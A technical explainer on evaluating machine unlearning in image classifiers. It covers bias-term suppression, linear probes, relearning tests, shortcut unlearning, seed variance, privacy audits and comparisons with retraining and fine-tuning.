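SalUn corrected most of the toxic sentences, but it also classified 39 per cent of the harmless sentences about LGBTQ people as toxic. A moderation system built on it would let less abuse through, but it would also delete ordinary posts about the same people. An average over the whole retain set would largely hide this problem. If the 13 groups are about equal in size, these harmless sentences make up about 4 per cent of the retain set, so the 37-point drop in accuracy on them would lower the average by only about 1.5 points.

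Cheng and colleagues' method struck the best balance among the unlearning methods, with GDR fairly close behind. Retraining still did better on all three sets. The retrained classifier recognised 91 per cent of toxic sentences about LGBTQ people even though its training data contained none, presumably because it had learned to recognise toxic language from sentences about the other groups.

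## Classes that seem forgotten but are not

A model can misclassify every image of a class and still retain nearly everything it learned about that class. Sometimes the final layer never outputs the class as the prediction, although the earlier layers respond to its images as before. In other cases the model has learned a shortcut, a feature that often appears with the class but doesn't define it, and unlearning may weaken the model's use of the shortcut more than its knowledge of the class.

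### How one number can hide a class

The final layer computes the score of class *k* for an image *x* as

*z*ₖ = *w*ₖ · φ(*x*) + *b*ₖ

Here φ(*x*) is the list of features from the earlier layers, *w*ₖ holds the weights for the class, and *b*ₖ is its bias term, which is the same for every image. Suppose someone subtracts 15 from the bias term for "cat". This is what happens to a photo of a cat:

| Class | Contribution of the features | Bias term | Score | Probability | New score | New probability |
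|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 3.9 | 0.1 | 4.0 | 0.798 | −11.0 | 0.000001 |
| Dog | 2.5 | 0.0 | 2.5 | 0.178 | 2.5 | 0.881 |
| Frog | 0.6 | −0.1 | 0.5 | 0.024 | 0.5 | 0.119 |

The network now classifies the photo as a dog. The features it computes for the photo have not changed, and adding 15 to the bias term would restore the original prediction.

Lowering a class's bias term might be enough for a shop that only wants its classifier to stop predicting a discontinued product. But it does not repair confusion between two classes that should both stay, since lowering the bias term for "dog" would also make the classifier label some real dogs as cats.

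Ordinary training on the retain set also lowers a forgotten class's bias term. The loss has the same gradient with respect to a class's bias term as with respect to its score. The forgotten class is never the label in the retain set, so each training step lowers its bias term a little, and by less as the class's probability approaches zero.

### BiasShift and the measures meant to expose it

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Classification-Head Bias in Class-Level Machine Unlearning*, turned the subtraction into a baseline called BiasShift, which lowers the bias terms of the forgotten classes by a constant and changes no other parameters. They use it to test the usual measures of unlearning, which are accuracy on the retained classes, accuracy on the forgotten classes and running time. They don't recommend it as an unlearning method.

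They also propose three measures of how far the bias terms of forgotten classes stand out:

- The **Bias Stability Coefficient** is 1 / (1 + *d*), where *d* is the absolute difference between the mean bias term of the forgotten classes and that of the retained classes.
- The **Median Bias Gap** is σ(median forgotten bias term − lowest retained bias term), where σ(*t*) = 1 / (1 + *e*⁻ᵗ).
- The **Minimal Bias Score** is the same, but with the lowest forgotten bias term instead of the median.

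All three are percentages, and higher is meant to be better. For the last two, a value below 50 per cent means that the forgotten bias term is lower than every retained one. These are results for removing one CIFAR-10 class from a ResNet-18, with *d* worked out from the coefficient:

| Method | Retained classes | Forgotten class | Time | Stability coefficient | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.53% | 93.20% | – | 97.1% | 0.03 |
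| Retraining | 95.67% | 0% | 1,972 s | 86.3% | 0.16 |
| SCRUB | 95.66% | 0% | 314 s | 61.1% | 0.64 |
| NegGrad+ | 92.17% | 8.10% | 189 s | 87.5% | 0.14 |
| SSD | 85.24% | 38.76% | 29 s | 99.5% | 0.005 |
| BiasShift | 96.14% | 0% | 0.018 s | 6.3% | 14.97 |

BiasShift matches retraining in accuracy on the forgotten class and beats it on the other two conventional measures. Accuracy on the retained classes rises because the network can no longer mistake their images for the forgotten class. The same subtraction also reduced accuracy on the forgotten class to zero on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes.

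Checking the bias terms immediately exposes BiasShift but reveals much less about the other methods. Zheng and colleagues interpret the lower coefficients of methods such as SCRUB as a sign that they also depend on suppressing the bias term. However, SCRUB's gap is only 0.64. Subtracting that much from the cat score in the example would lower the probability of "cat" from 0.80 to 0.68, and the network would still predict "cat". Most of the change must therefore be elsewhere in the network.

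A high coefficient does not show that a method has worked, either. The original network has forgotten nothing, yet it scores higher than the retrained one. SSD has the best score in the table, although its network still recognises 39 per cent of the forgotten class.

The two remedies that Zheng and colleagues propose keep the bias terms close together. The first, TS-BGRM (Two-Stage Bias Gradient Reversal Mechanism), trains the final layer briefly on the forget set while reversing the gradient for the forgotten classes' bias terms, then trains it normally on the retain set. The second, LB-HR (Lower-Bound Hinge Regularization), trains on the retain set with a penalty that applies only when a forgotten class's bias term *b* falls below a chosen minimum:

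penalty = λ × max(0, *b*_min − *b*)²

On CIFAR-10, TS-BGRM and LB-HR both reduced accuracy on the forgotten class to zero. TS-BGRM kept 96.70 per cent accuracy on the other classes and took 11 seconds, while LB-HR kept 95.89 per cent and took 40 seconds. Their stability coefficients were 97.2 and 97.0 per cent, respectively.

Both remedies freeze all the layers before the final one, so they cannot remove anything those layers learned about the class. They move the suppression from the bias term into the final layer's weights. This makes it harder for an outsider to work out which class is missing, which may help privacy. But a network whose bias terms look normal can still have all its features for the class.

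### Probing the hidden layers

A linear probe is a more demanding check. It is a new linear classifier trained on the frozen features of the unlearned network, using images of every class, including the forgotten one. If the probe recognises new images of the forgotten class, the features still distinguish that class from the others.

*An Illusion of Unlearning?* (Gao, Unal and colleagues, 2026) applied this check to ResNet-18 networks that had unlearned one CIFAR-10 class. Random relabelling reduced the network's own accuracy on the class to zero within the first few steps, but the features barely changed during unlearning. Afterwards, a probe still recognised 92.5 per cent of the class's images, almost as many as in the original network (94.0 per cent).

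A probe on a retrained network also does surprisingly well on this check, recognising 77.4 per cent of the images even though the network never trained on the class. Features learned from other classes carry over to new ones, so a network trained on cats and horses can probably help a probe recognise dogs. *Do Vision Models Truly Forget?* (2026) therefore measures the gap between the probe's accuracy on the unlearned network and its accuracy on a retrained one. By this measure, random relabelling left about 15 points of excess information, while SCRUB and NegGrad+ left none.

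The comparison is less clear on CIFAR-100, where the probe recognised 85.2 per cent of the forgotten images in the retrained network and 75.0 per cent in the original. A CIFAR-100 class has only 100 test images, so results for a single class are noisy.

Gao and colleagues also attribute the suppression to the final-layer weights. In a network trained until it fits its data almost perfectly, the features of each class cluster around their average, and the class's final-layer weights point in the same direction as that average. They prove that, if the averages stay fixed, the best solution for NegGrad makes the forgotten class's weights point in the opposite direction to its average. This is consistent with the small gaps in the bias terms, since the weights alone can suppress a class.

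Experiments support the explanation. When SCRUB could change only the final layer, accuracy was still zero on the forgotten CIFAR-10 class and 93.1 per cent on the others, compared with 91.4 when it could change the whole network. *An Information Theoretic Evaluation Metric For Strong Unlearning* (2024) had already shown that a method limited to the final layer could score very well on the usual output tests. Goel and colleagues' confusion test catches such shallow changes because both classes stay in the retain set, but that test has no equivalent when a whole class is forgotten.

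The remedy from Gao and colleagues fixes each class's final-layer weights to the average of its features, so the weights cannot move away from those features. With this constraint, UNSIR, which trains on error-maximising noise, lowered the probe's accuracy from 85.3 to 31.2 per cent, well below the figure for the retrained network. Accuracy on the other classes stayed at about 92 per cent. Random relabelling did much worse, since the constrained network still recognised 80.7 per cent of the forgotten class directly, a failure that an ordinary accuracy test can detect.

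### Removing a class at every depth

Hatami, Aalishah and Monosov (2026), in *Class Unlearning via Depth-Aware Removal of Forget-Specific Directions*, edit the hidden layers themselves. Their method, DAMP (Depth-Aware Modulation by Projection), needs no further training of the network. It divides the network into five stages and does the following at each one:

1. Average the features of each class.
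2. Subtract from the forgotten class's average whatever a combination of the retained classes' averages can reproduce. The remainder, scaled to length 1, is a direction *q* specific to the forgotten class.
3. Make the next layer less sensitive to that direction by replacing its weights *W* with *W*(*I* − α*qq*ᵀ).

The matrix *qq*ᵀ projects the input onto *q*. If α is 1, the part of the input along *q* has no effect on the next layer, and if α is 0, nothing changes. The method sets α to (2*a* − 1) × (stage / 5), where *a* is the accuracy of a probe that separates the forgotten class from the rest. With an accuracy of 0.9 at the third stage, α is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. Early stages get weaker edits because they detect general patterns used to recognize all classes.

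Hatami and colleagues measure the effect inside the network with selectivity, which they define as the drop in how well a probe separates the forgotten class, minus the drop in a probe's accuracy on the retained classes. If the first measure drops by 28 points and the second by 3, selectivity is 25. In a small five-layer network that had to forget cats and dogs, most existing methods had selectivity near or below zero, while DAMP's was closer to that of a retrained network. DAMP also produced distances between classes in the deepest layer that were more like a retrained network's.

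DAMP does not change the bias terms. When the researchers changed them by the same amounts as retraining had, accuracy stayed the same, which shows that the forgetting did not depend on them. The researchers also warn that a large negative bias term does not prove that forgetting succeeded or failed.

Accuracy alone would not reveal that a class only seems forgotten. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, DAMP reached 86.20 per cent accuracy on the retained classes and zero on the forgotten one. Logit masking, which prevents the network from predicting the forgotten class, reached 86.82 per cent and zero without changing any weights.

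The evidence for DAMP has weaknesses. The method removes directions that a linear classifier can use, and selectivity is also measured with linear classifiers, so both could miss information in a more complicated form. DAMP also assumes that the average represents a class well. When it was used to make the small network forget ten Tiny ImageNet classes, accuracy on the other classes fell from 54.8 to 34.7 per cent. Although the formula for α has no settings to tune, Hatami and colleagues raised α by a constant in some experiments, by 3 in one case. DAMP multiplies the next layer's response to *q* by 1 − α, so an α of 3 or more reverses the response and at least doubles it instead of removing it.

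### How easily the class comes back

Relearning tests measure how much effort it takes to restore a class. *Source-Free Class Relearning* does this without training on any images. It generates random feature vectors and runs them through the final layer. It keeps the predicted labels of the vectors classified with the most confidence and assigns the forgotten class's label to those classified with the least, which tend to lie near class boundaries. The test then trains only the final layer on these vectors and measures accuracy on real images.

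The next table compares these results with those of Gao and colleagues. Both studies removed single classes from a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, and all figures are average accuracies on the forgotten class.

| Method | Linear probe | Before relearning | After relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 77.4% | 0% | 32.7% |
| NegGrad+ | 67.1% | 0% | 23.1% |
| SCRUB | 74.8% | 0% | 33.2% |
| Random labels | 92.5% | 12.8% | 71.6% |
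| SalUn | 92.6% | 8.4% | 80.9% |
| DELETE | – | 0% | 95.2% |

The retrained network is again the right comparison, because it could recognise a third of the class's images after relearning even though it had never trained on the class before. In both tests, the same methods leave the most knowledge of the class in the network. DELETE's result is the most striking, since its network had seemed to have forgotten the class completely. After relearning, it recognised the class about as well as an original network, and its accuracy on the other classes was still 90.8 per cent.

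Good results on CIFAR-10 did not carry over to CIFAR-100, where SCRUB's accuracy after relearning averaged 75.0 per cent, compared with 46.7 for retraining.

Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, measured relearning speed instead. They trained each network on five images of the forgotten class and counted the epochs until it recognised 90 per cent of that class's test images. Seven of ten retrained networks reached that level, in 44 to 48 epochs. Networks unlearned with SSD needed only 25 to 35 epochs and were still 79 to 83 per cent accurate on the other classes, so they had kept information that helped them relearn the forgotten class.

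After unlearning with SCRUB, the network relearned the forgotten class in only 4 or 5 epochs, but by then its accuracy on all the other classes was zero. It had presumably started to give every image the forgotten label, so the fast relearning is little evidence of how much information about the class had survived unlearning. Relearning speed is therefore informative only when accuracy on the retained classes is reported with it.

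Random relabelling never reached 90 per cent in this test, although the other two studies found that it left a lot behind. The studies used different versions and settings, and five images help much less than the full training set that a probe uses. A method's results elsewhere can't replace testing the network at hand.

Two other checks do not retrain the network on the forgotten class. *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* (2026) retrains the final layer on only the retained classes. Accuracy on the forgotten class should then stay at zero, so any recovery suggests that the network still retains information about the class. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) identifies hidden features specific to the class and restores them in the unlearned network. If the old predictions return, the class was suppressed rather than deleted.

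### When the shortcut goes first

None of these tests distinguishes a class from the shortcut that accompanies it. *Easy to Learn, Yet Hard to Forget* reports that a biased network made to forget a class mainly loses the shortcut, and calls this shortcut unlearning. For example, if a network that relies on water to identify waterbirds is made to forget them, it might stop responding to water but still recognise the birds. It could then become better at recognising waterbirds on land, which is the opposite of the intended effect.

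The evidence comes from ResNet-50 networks trained on a stated mix of 99.5 per cent bias-aligned and 0.5 per cent bias-conflicting images. During the original training, the loss fell first on the bias-aligned images. Under NegGrad, it rose much more on the bias-conflicting ones. At one point, however, that loss dropped sharply, and the paper reports that accuracy on the bias-conflicting images rose. After unlearning, a linear probe trained to identify the shortcut, such as the background, became much less accurate.

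The final accuracies suggest a different conclusion. The paper reports the accuracy on the forgotten class, the accuracy gap between the two groups in that class, and the accuracy of the better-recognised group. Subtracting the gap from the better group's accuracy gives the other group's accuracy, and the average for the class shows which group is the large, bias-aligned one. CUPID is the paper's own method.

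| Data | Method | Whole forgotten class | Bias-aligned | Bias-conflicting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | NegGrad | 35.0% | 36.4% | 7.2% |
| Waterbirds | CUPID | 6.9% | 7.3% | 0% |
| BAR | NegGrad | 58.6% | 58.9% | 2.3% |
| BAR | CUPID | 7.7% | 7.7% | 0% |
| Biased NICO++ | NegGrad | 22.3% | 22.4% | 7.3% |
| Biased NICO++ | CUPID | 7.7% | 7.8% | 0.1% |

(The Waterbirds averages fit a mix of 95 to 5, not 99.5 to 0.5.)

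After NegGrad, the network apparently still relied heavily on the background. On a balanced Waterbirds test set, its accuracy was 45 per cent on bias-aligned images and 2 per cent on the rest. A network that had forgotten the background but could still recognise the bird would do about equally well on both groups.

A simpler process could produce the same pattern. If unlearning lowers the "waterbird" score of all images by a similar amount, as shifting the bias term would, waterbirds on land are the first to be misclassified because their scores were already lower. The rise in accuracy on bias-conflicting images may have been real but reversed by later steps. The probe is inconclusive because it measured only the shortcut. General damage to the features would also make the background harder to identify, so only a second probe for the type of bird could show that the class had survived.

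### How CUPID works

CUPID (Causal Unlearning via Pathway Identification and Disentanglement) tries to make the network forget the class itself. It uses only the forget set and has three stages.

The first stage divides the forget set by sharpness, which is how much an image's loss rises after a small change to the weights. The method treats the sharpest 5 per cent as images the network recognises by the class's real features, and the rest as images it recognises by the shortcut.

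The second stage divides the weights by a score that estimates how much the loss would rise if each weight were set to zero. The score for a weight θ is ½θ² × *h*, where *h* is the average second derivative of the loss on the sharp images with respect to θ. The higher-scoring half of the weights forms the "causal pathway", and the other half forms the "bias pathway".

The third stage splits the gradient. Let *g* be the gradient on the whole forget set and *c* the gradient on the sharp images. The part of *g* that points along *c* is

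*p* = (*g* · *c* / ‖*c*‖²) *c*

CUPID moves the weights in the causal pathway along *p*, with sharper images counting more, and those in the bias pathway along the remainder, *g* − *p*. Suppose a network has two weights, *g* is (3, 1) and *c* is (1, 1). Then *p* is (2, 2) and the remainder is (1, −1). If the first weight is in the causal pathway and the second is in the bias pathway, CUPID moves them in the direction (2, −1), leaving the sharpness factor out of this example. Plain gradient ascent would move them in the direction (3, 1).

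CUPID removed more of the forgotten class than any other approximate method in the comparison. Its accuracy on the retained classes was 95.9 per cent on BAR and 91.8 per cent on Biased NICO++, about 1 and 2 points below NegGrad's. But every method ran for one epoch at the same low learning rate, and NegGrad would have forgotten more if it had run for more steps. It is also unclear how much each stage of CUPID contributes, because two partial versions are reported to have a higher average accuracy on the forgotten class than on its best-recognised group, which is impossible.

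The Waterbirds result means little because the dataset has only two classes. A program that always outputs "landbird" would score 100 per cent on the retained class and zero on the forgotten one, beating CUPID. The other two datasets still have several classes to tell apart after one is forgotten, but BiasShift with a large enough constant would also reduce accuracy on the forgotten class to zero. Low accuracy alone therefore can't show that CUPID removed the class's real features.

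### Could the accident serve as a repair?

Forgetting a class is not guaranteed to remove its shortcut first. In the two-weight bird classifier from the discussion of spurious cues, gradient ascent on a gull over the ocean lowered the shape weight and the background weight equally. The dip in the loss on bias-conflicting images makes it attractive to start unlearning waterbirds and stop early to get a network that no longer relies on water, but this may weaken the network's use of shape just as much.

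The procedure also worsens the network's performance on a class that the user wants to keep. By the end of the Waterbirds run, the network misclassified almost two-thirds of the waterbirds in the training set. Deliberate repairs use a different kind of forget set. In the red-patch experiment in *Bias-Aware Machine Unlearning*, for example, the birds without a patch stayed in the retain set.

To rely on early stopping, a developer would need to measure accuracy on held-out data throughout the run, separately for the bias-aligned and bias-conflicting images of every class. A repair should raise accuracy on the bias-conflicting images while keeping it high on the bias-aligned ones, and the same stopping rule should work on fresh images, with other classes and in repeated runs. Probe accuracy should fall for the background and stay the same for the bird. These checks require labelled bias-conflicting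 images, such as waterbirds on land, and a developer who has those could also train on them directly.

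## Judging a repair against retraining and simpler fixes

A developer who has repaired a classifier must decide whether to replace the original with the repaired version. The forget error is a poor basis for that decision because it covers only training images, while users will submit new ones. A simpler fix might have worked just as well as unlearning.

### Five checks in order

1. Measure accuracy on unseen examples of the affected classes or groups, scored against their correct labels. For swapped labels, these are new cats and dogs. For Waterbirds, they are new birds on the unusual background. If accuracy is no higher than the original model's, reject the repair and stop.
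2. Measure accuracy on all other unseen examples, having decided beforehand how large a loss is acceptable.
3. Find the class or group with the lowest accuracy. Reject the repair if this figure is lower than the original model's worst.
4. Repeat the repair with other random seeds and run the first three checks on each result.
5. Compare the cost with that of the simplest fix that passes the same checks.

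A repair that fails the first check has left the fault in place, so it needs no further evaluation, however fast the method was. Composite scores can hide such a failure, as when Co-BUM ranked a nearly useless smile detector first. If the aim was to remove a whole class, the first check should also probe the hidden layers, because zero accuracy on the class is weak evidence of removal.

Suppose a classifier confuses cats with dogs because of swapped labels. These made-up results cover 1,000 unseen images of each class:

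| True class | Before: cat / dog / frog | After: cat / dog / frog |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 600 / 380 / 20 | 880 / 70 / 50 |
| Dog | 360 / 610 / 30 | 100 / 550 / 350 |
| Frog | 20 / 20 / 960 | 10 / 10 / 980 |

The repair cuts the confusion between cats and dogs from 740 images to 170. Total mistakes on the two classes fall from 790 to 570, and overall accuracy rises from 72.3 to 80.3 per cent. Accuracy on frogs also improves, so the repair passes the first two checks. It fails the third because the lowest class accuracy drops from 60 per cent, for cats, to 55 per cent, for dogs. The classifier now mislabels 350 dogs as frogs, up from 30.

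With 1,000 dogs in the test set, the standard error of the change in accuracy on them is about 2 points, so a fall of 6 points is probably real. With 100 dogs, the standard error would be about 7 points, and the same fall could easily be chance.

### How much results vary between runs

A random seed is a number that fixes the random choices in a run, such as the initial weights and the order of the images. Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning*, distinguish the seed used to train the original model from the seed used to unlearn. Many researchers train one original model and run unlearning on it several times, but Lanyon and colleagues trained 75 original models for each task and ran unlearning ten times on each.

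With *I* training seeds and *J* unlearning seeds for each, the variance of the average result is

(σ²_train + σ²_unlearn / *J*) / *I*

For UNSIR, which trains on error-maximising noise, the variance of accuracy on a forgotten class averaged 38.6 between original models and 22.9 between unlearning runs from the same model. Ten unlearning runs from one original model therefore give a standard error of 6.4 points, while one run from each of ten original models gives 2.5 points. More runs from a single original model cannot reduce the standard error below 6.2 points, the standard deviation between original models. Accuracy on the retained classes hardly varied.

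A researcher who wants to recommend a method to others needs to test it on several original models. A developer with one faulty classifier can vary only the unlearning seed, which shows whether the repair of that classifier is reliable but gives little evidence about other classifiers.

### Why similar weights and test error prove little

Researchers sometimes argue that unlearning succeeded by showing that the network's weights or test error are close to those of a retrained network. Goel and colleagues proved in 2022 that two networks can be arbitrarily close in both weights and test error and still differ greatly in fairness and robustness. They measured unfairness by the gap in accuracy between two groups, and robustness by adversarial error, the share of inputs for which some small change leads to a wrong answer.

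A simplified version of their proof uses three features. Both networks compute

score = *x*₁ + *x*₂ + *k* · *x*₃

and answer "positive" if the score is above zero. In both, the later layers multiply the third feature by 1,000,000. Its weight in the first layer is 0 in network 1 and 0.001 in network 2, so *k* is 0 in one and 1,000 in the other. All the other weights are identical.

In a hypothetical dataset, 99 per cent of examples belong to a majority group with features (1, 1, 0) for positives and (−1, −1, 0) for negatives. The other 1 per cent belong to a minority group with features (1, 1, −1) for positives and (−1, −1, 1) for negatives. Network 1 ignores the third feature and classifies everything correctly. Network 2 gives the positive minority example a score of 2 − 1,000 = −998, which is wrong, and gets the negative one wrong in the same way.

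| | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Test error | 0% | 1% |
| Accuracy on the majority | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy on the minority | 100% | 0% |
| Error when the third feature can change by 0.01 | 0% | 100% |

The last row follows because changing (1, 1, 0) to (1, 1, −0.01) lowers network 2's score from 2 to −8. The smaller the minority, the closer the two test errors become, while the gap in fairness stays at its maximum. (The printed theorem swaps the two networks in its statement about robustness, but in the proof network 2 is worse on both counts.)

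The theorem shows that small weight distance and similar test error, even together, do not prove that a repair has removed a bias. It does not show that ordinary training produces such extreme networks, but Li and colleagues found a milder version of the problem in practice. They used four methods to unlearn 1,000 images of one CIFAR-10 class, and each left the network at the same normalised distance from the retrained one, 0.0208. The four networks recognised 100, 97.5, 91.8 and 0 per cent of the forgotten images, and the last had also lost 11 points of test accuracy.

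### Retraining is one reference among many

Goel and colleagues also object to treating one retrained network as the only right answer. They count unlearning as successful if some training procedure could have produced the model from the retain set alone. A different learning rate or number of epochs would be as legitimate as the original and would produce a different network. An extreme example is a network with random weights, which carries no information about the forget set but is very far from any retrained model. It is also useless as a classifier, so removing the forget set's influence is not enough to repair a model.

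Closeness to a retrained network is not enough either. Kurmanji and colleagues cite a proof by Thudi and colleagues that training on two data sets that share no examples can produce arbitrarily similar weights.

Some unlearning methods cannot consistently match a retrained network, because their result depends on the order in which the model saw its training data. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, study models trained on several data sets in sequence. In linear regression, two models trained on the same sets in a different order start unlearning with slightly different weights. Gradient ascent on the forget set then enlarges part of that difference at every step. If that part grows by 10 per cent per step, it is about 117 times as large after 50 steps, so the two models cannot both end up close to one retrained reference.

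Yu and colleagues found a similar dependence on order in language models. In one 8-billion-parameter model, the same gradient ascent lowered the log probability of the unwanted responses by 14.9 if the model had learned them in the first of four stages, but by 2.9 if it had learned them in the last. The theorem covers only methods that use the forget set alone, so it does not apply to SCRUB or NegGrad+. It may also matter less for image classifiers, which usually train on all their data in shuffled order.

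Retraining did worse than doing nothing in one experiment, though the comparison may have been unfair. *Forget or Fine-tune?* tested training sets that contained photos from outside the ten CIFAR-10 classes, each with an arbitrary CIFAR-10 label. When these made up 60 per cent of the data, the original network reached 95.11 per cent test accuracy, while a network retrained without them reached 90.98 per cent. However, the original network's accuracy was exactly the same when the stray photos made up only 30 per cent, although it should then have had 15,000 more correctly labelled photos to learn from. The original may therefore have trained on more correct photos than the retrained network did.

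A retrained network is therefore more useful as a benchmark than as a model to copy. If a repaired classifier does better than the retrained one on unseen images of cats and dogs, the difference between them doesn't mean the repair failed.

### What membership inference reveals

Goel and colleagues use a simple membership inference attack to test whether a model trained on a particular image. The attack uses only the model's output probabilities. On half of the images, it chooses the threshold that best separates forgotten images from unseen images of the same class, and it then tests that threshold on the other half.

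A very high forget error can make such attacks easy. Suppose a model misclassifies 80 per cent of the forgotten photos of a class but only 20 per cent of unseen ones. With equal numbers of each, an attacker who guesses "deleted" for every misclassified photo will be right 80 per cent of the time. If both error rates were 20 per cent, the same rule would be right half the time. This is why SCRUB needed its rewinding step for privacy.

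When unlearning is used for repair, the privacy risk is usually small. Few people would mind if an attacker learned that the training set once contained a particular mislabelled photo of a cat. A successful repair also makes the model classify that photo as a cat, as it would most cat photos it was not trained on, so the photo's high error against its wrong label does not make it stand out. Privacy does matter if the bad examples are faces or medical scans.

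Naderloui, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning*, argue that average attack accuracy understates the risk to individual images. Their audit, RULI, trains 90 extra networks on different selections of the data. Each target image is in the training set of some networks, which then unlearn it, and absent from others. From these networks, RULI estimates how the model's confidence on that image is distributed in each case and computes

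Λ = *p*(confidence | the model unlearned the image) / *p*(confidence | the model never trained on it)

Both groups of networks go through unlearning, so the ratio isolates the effect of the one image. A high ratio suggests that the image was deleted. A second ratio compares the unlearned networks with networks that never trained on the image and never went through unlearning. It measures how closely unlearning matches retraining.

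After unlearning with SCRUB on CIFAR-10, the attack was right 51.75 per cent of the time on randomly chosen images, and 68.27 per cent of the time on strongly memorised images that SCRUB had unlearned together with weakly memorised ones. Naderloui and colleagues suspect that averaging the gradient over a mixed batch makes it too weak to unlearn the strongly memorised images.

The audit also uncovered damage that matters for repair. Some strongly memorised images stayed in the retain set, so the model should have kept getting them right:

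| Method | Whole retain set | Strongly memorised retained images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 99.79% | 96.19% | 90.71% |
| SCRUB | 97.58% | 70.10% | 89.63% |
| NegGrad+ | 96.93% | 80.96% | 85.74% |
| Gradient ascent, then fine-tuning | 94.42% | 62.50% | 84.24% |
| ℓ1-sparse | 94.84% | 45.10% | 88.36% |

SCRUB lost 26 points on these images compared with retraining but only about 1 point on test images, so most users would not notice the loss. However, networks tend to memorise unusual examples, and a waterbird on land is unusual in Waterbirds. The loss could therefore fall mainly on a rare group, which is another reason to check the worst group separately. Running the full audit for 1,200 target images took about 36 times as much computation as training one of the extra networks.

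### Fine-tuning on corrected labels

If the correct labels are known, the most direct fix is to relabel the mislabelled images and continue training. This keeps images that unlearning throws away. In Goel and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test, deleting the mislabelled images leaves 2,000 cats and 2,000 dogs, while relabelling them leaves 4,000 of each.

The main experiments on swapped labels do not test fine-tuning with corrected labels. Kurmanji and colleagues and *Forget or Fine-tune?* both fine-tune only on the retain set, without the corrected images, so we cannot tell from their results whether SCRUB or any other unlearning method beats correcting the labels.

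Correction may leave traces of the original data in the model. *Machine Unlearning of Features and Labels* (2021) planted a telephone number in a novel, trained a language model on the text, then replaced the number with other words and trained for one more epoch. It measured memorisation with an exposure score, which rises as the model assigns the planted number a higher probability relative to other numbers of the same length. For a 15-digit number, this fine-tuning reduced the average score from 109 to 50, and the number could still be extracted. Retraining and the paper's own gradient-based updates both reduced the score to zero. Incomplete removal is a serious failure for privacy, but a classifier can retain a trace of a wrong label and still classify new images of cats correctly.

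*Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) proposes an intermediate option for future work, in which a single influence-based update moves the model towards the weights it would have had if trained with the corrected label.

### Retraining on cleaned data

Retraining without the bad examples is simple and usually accurate when the list of bad examples is complete. The case for unlearning is strongest when label errors depend on the content of the image, as human errors often do. When such errors affected half the labels of CIFAR-100, *Forget or Fine-tune?* found that unlearning by random relabelling came within about 3 points of retraining and took 1.15 minutes instead of 15.10.

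Plain fine-tuning on the retain set was nearly as good, though. It reached 62.62 per cent accuracy on the same task, compared with 63.92 for random relabelling, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. Unlearning had its clearest advantage when 30 per cent of the CIFAR-100 labels were wrong, with random relabelling reaching 65.08 per cent and fine-tuning 61.43. With random errors in 80 per cent of CIFAR-10 labels, the more elaborate MUNBa reached 79.73 per cent and fine-tuning 76.79.

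One way to make retraining cheaper is to split the data into parts in advance, train a separate network on each, and let the networks vote. Only networks whose part contains a forgotten image need retraining. This works for small requests but not for most repairs. As Goel and colleagues calculate, *n* forgotten images spread at random over *P* parts affect on average

*P* × (1 − (1 − 1/*P*)ⁿ)

of them. With 100 parts, ten images affect about 10 parts, but 500 images affect more than 99. When Li and colleagues tried such a scheme with five parts and 1,000 forgotten images, it took 96.5 per cent of the time of full retraining. Splitting the data had also lowered test accuracy from 93.24 to 83.82 per cent before any unlearning.

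### Retraining only the last layer

The main alternative for a classifier that relies on a background or a protected attribute is to retrain its last layer. In 2022, Kirichenko and colleagues proposed deep feature reweighting, which freezes the trained features and fits a new last layer on held-out examples, with equal numbers from every group. The idea is that a bird classifier, for example, has often learned features of both the bird and the background, and only its last layer is at fault, because it gives the background too much weight.

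Later work reported gains even when the held-out examples were as unbalanced as the training data, which seemed to make group labels unnecessary. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* by varying the balance of both sets while keeping their sizes fixed, with the smaller groups ranging from 5 to 100 per cent of the size of the larger ones. Last-layer retraining clearly improved worst-group accuracy only when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set, and reduced it when the held-out set was less balanced.

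Some methods achieve this balance without group labels. Automatic feature reweighting gives each held-out example a weight proportional to exp(−γ*p*), where *p* is the original model's probability for the correct class, and also adjusts for class size. If γ is 4, an image with a probability of 0.10 counts 30 times as much as one with 0.95. The method gives more weight to gulls in forests because the original model gets them wrong, but also to mislabelled images.

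Last-layer retraining takes little computation, but it needs enough rare examples. Holding out a fifth of the Waterbirds training set would provide only about 11 waterbirds on land, so a fully balanced set would have about 45 images.

Hill and colleagues do not compare any unlearning methods. Lu and Ji provide the closest comparison. In their tests, retraining on balanced groups clearly beat four unlearning methods on Waterbirds. On CelebA, it held up much better than they did when the misleading cue became stronger. When balanced examples are available, last-layer retraining is more sensible to try first.

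### When unlearning still has a case

Unlearning is attractive when developers know that labels are wrong but don't know the correct ones. They can't fine-tune on corrected labels in that case, but they can still fine-tune on the retain set. An unlearning method has to perform better than this simpler fix to justify its extra settings and risks.

Unlearning is also more attractive when retraining is slow, but again fine-tuning may provide most of the time saving. On the Food-101N photos, *Forget or Fine-tune?* reports that fine-tuning took 36 minutes, slightly less than random relabelling, and was about equally accurate.

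The case for unlearning is stronger when developers have lost access to most of the retain set, because fine-tuning on the small part that remains could overfit it. A method that needs only the forget set can still run, but it has no retained images to protect the other classes. Its result may also depend on how the original model was trained, according to Yu and colleagues' theorem.

Unlearning can also be preferable when the list of bad examples is incomplete, because retraining is then the wrong standard, as Newatia and colleagues point out. But SSD, which beat retraining on planted triggers, failed on swapped labels, so a developer has to know what kind of fault the model has before choosing unlearning for this reason.
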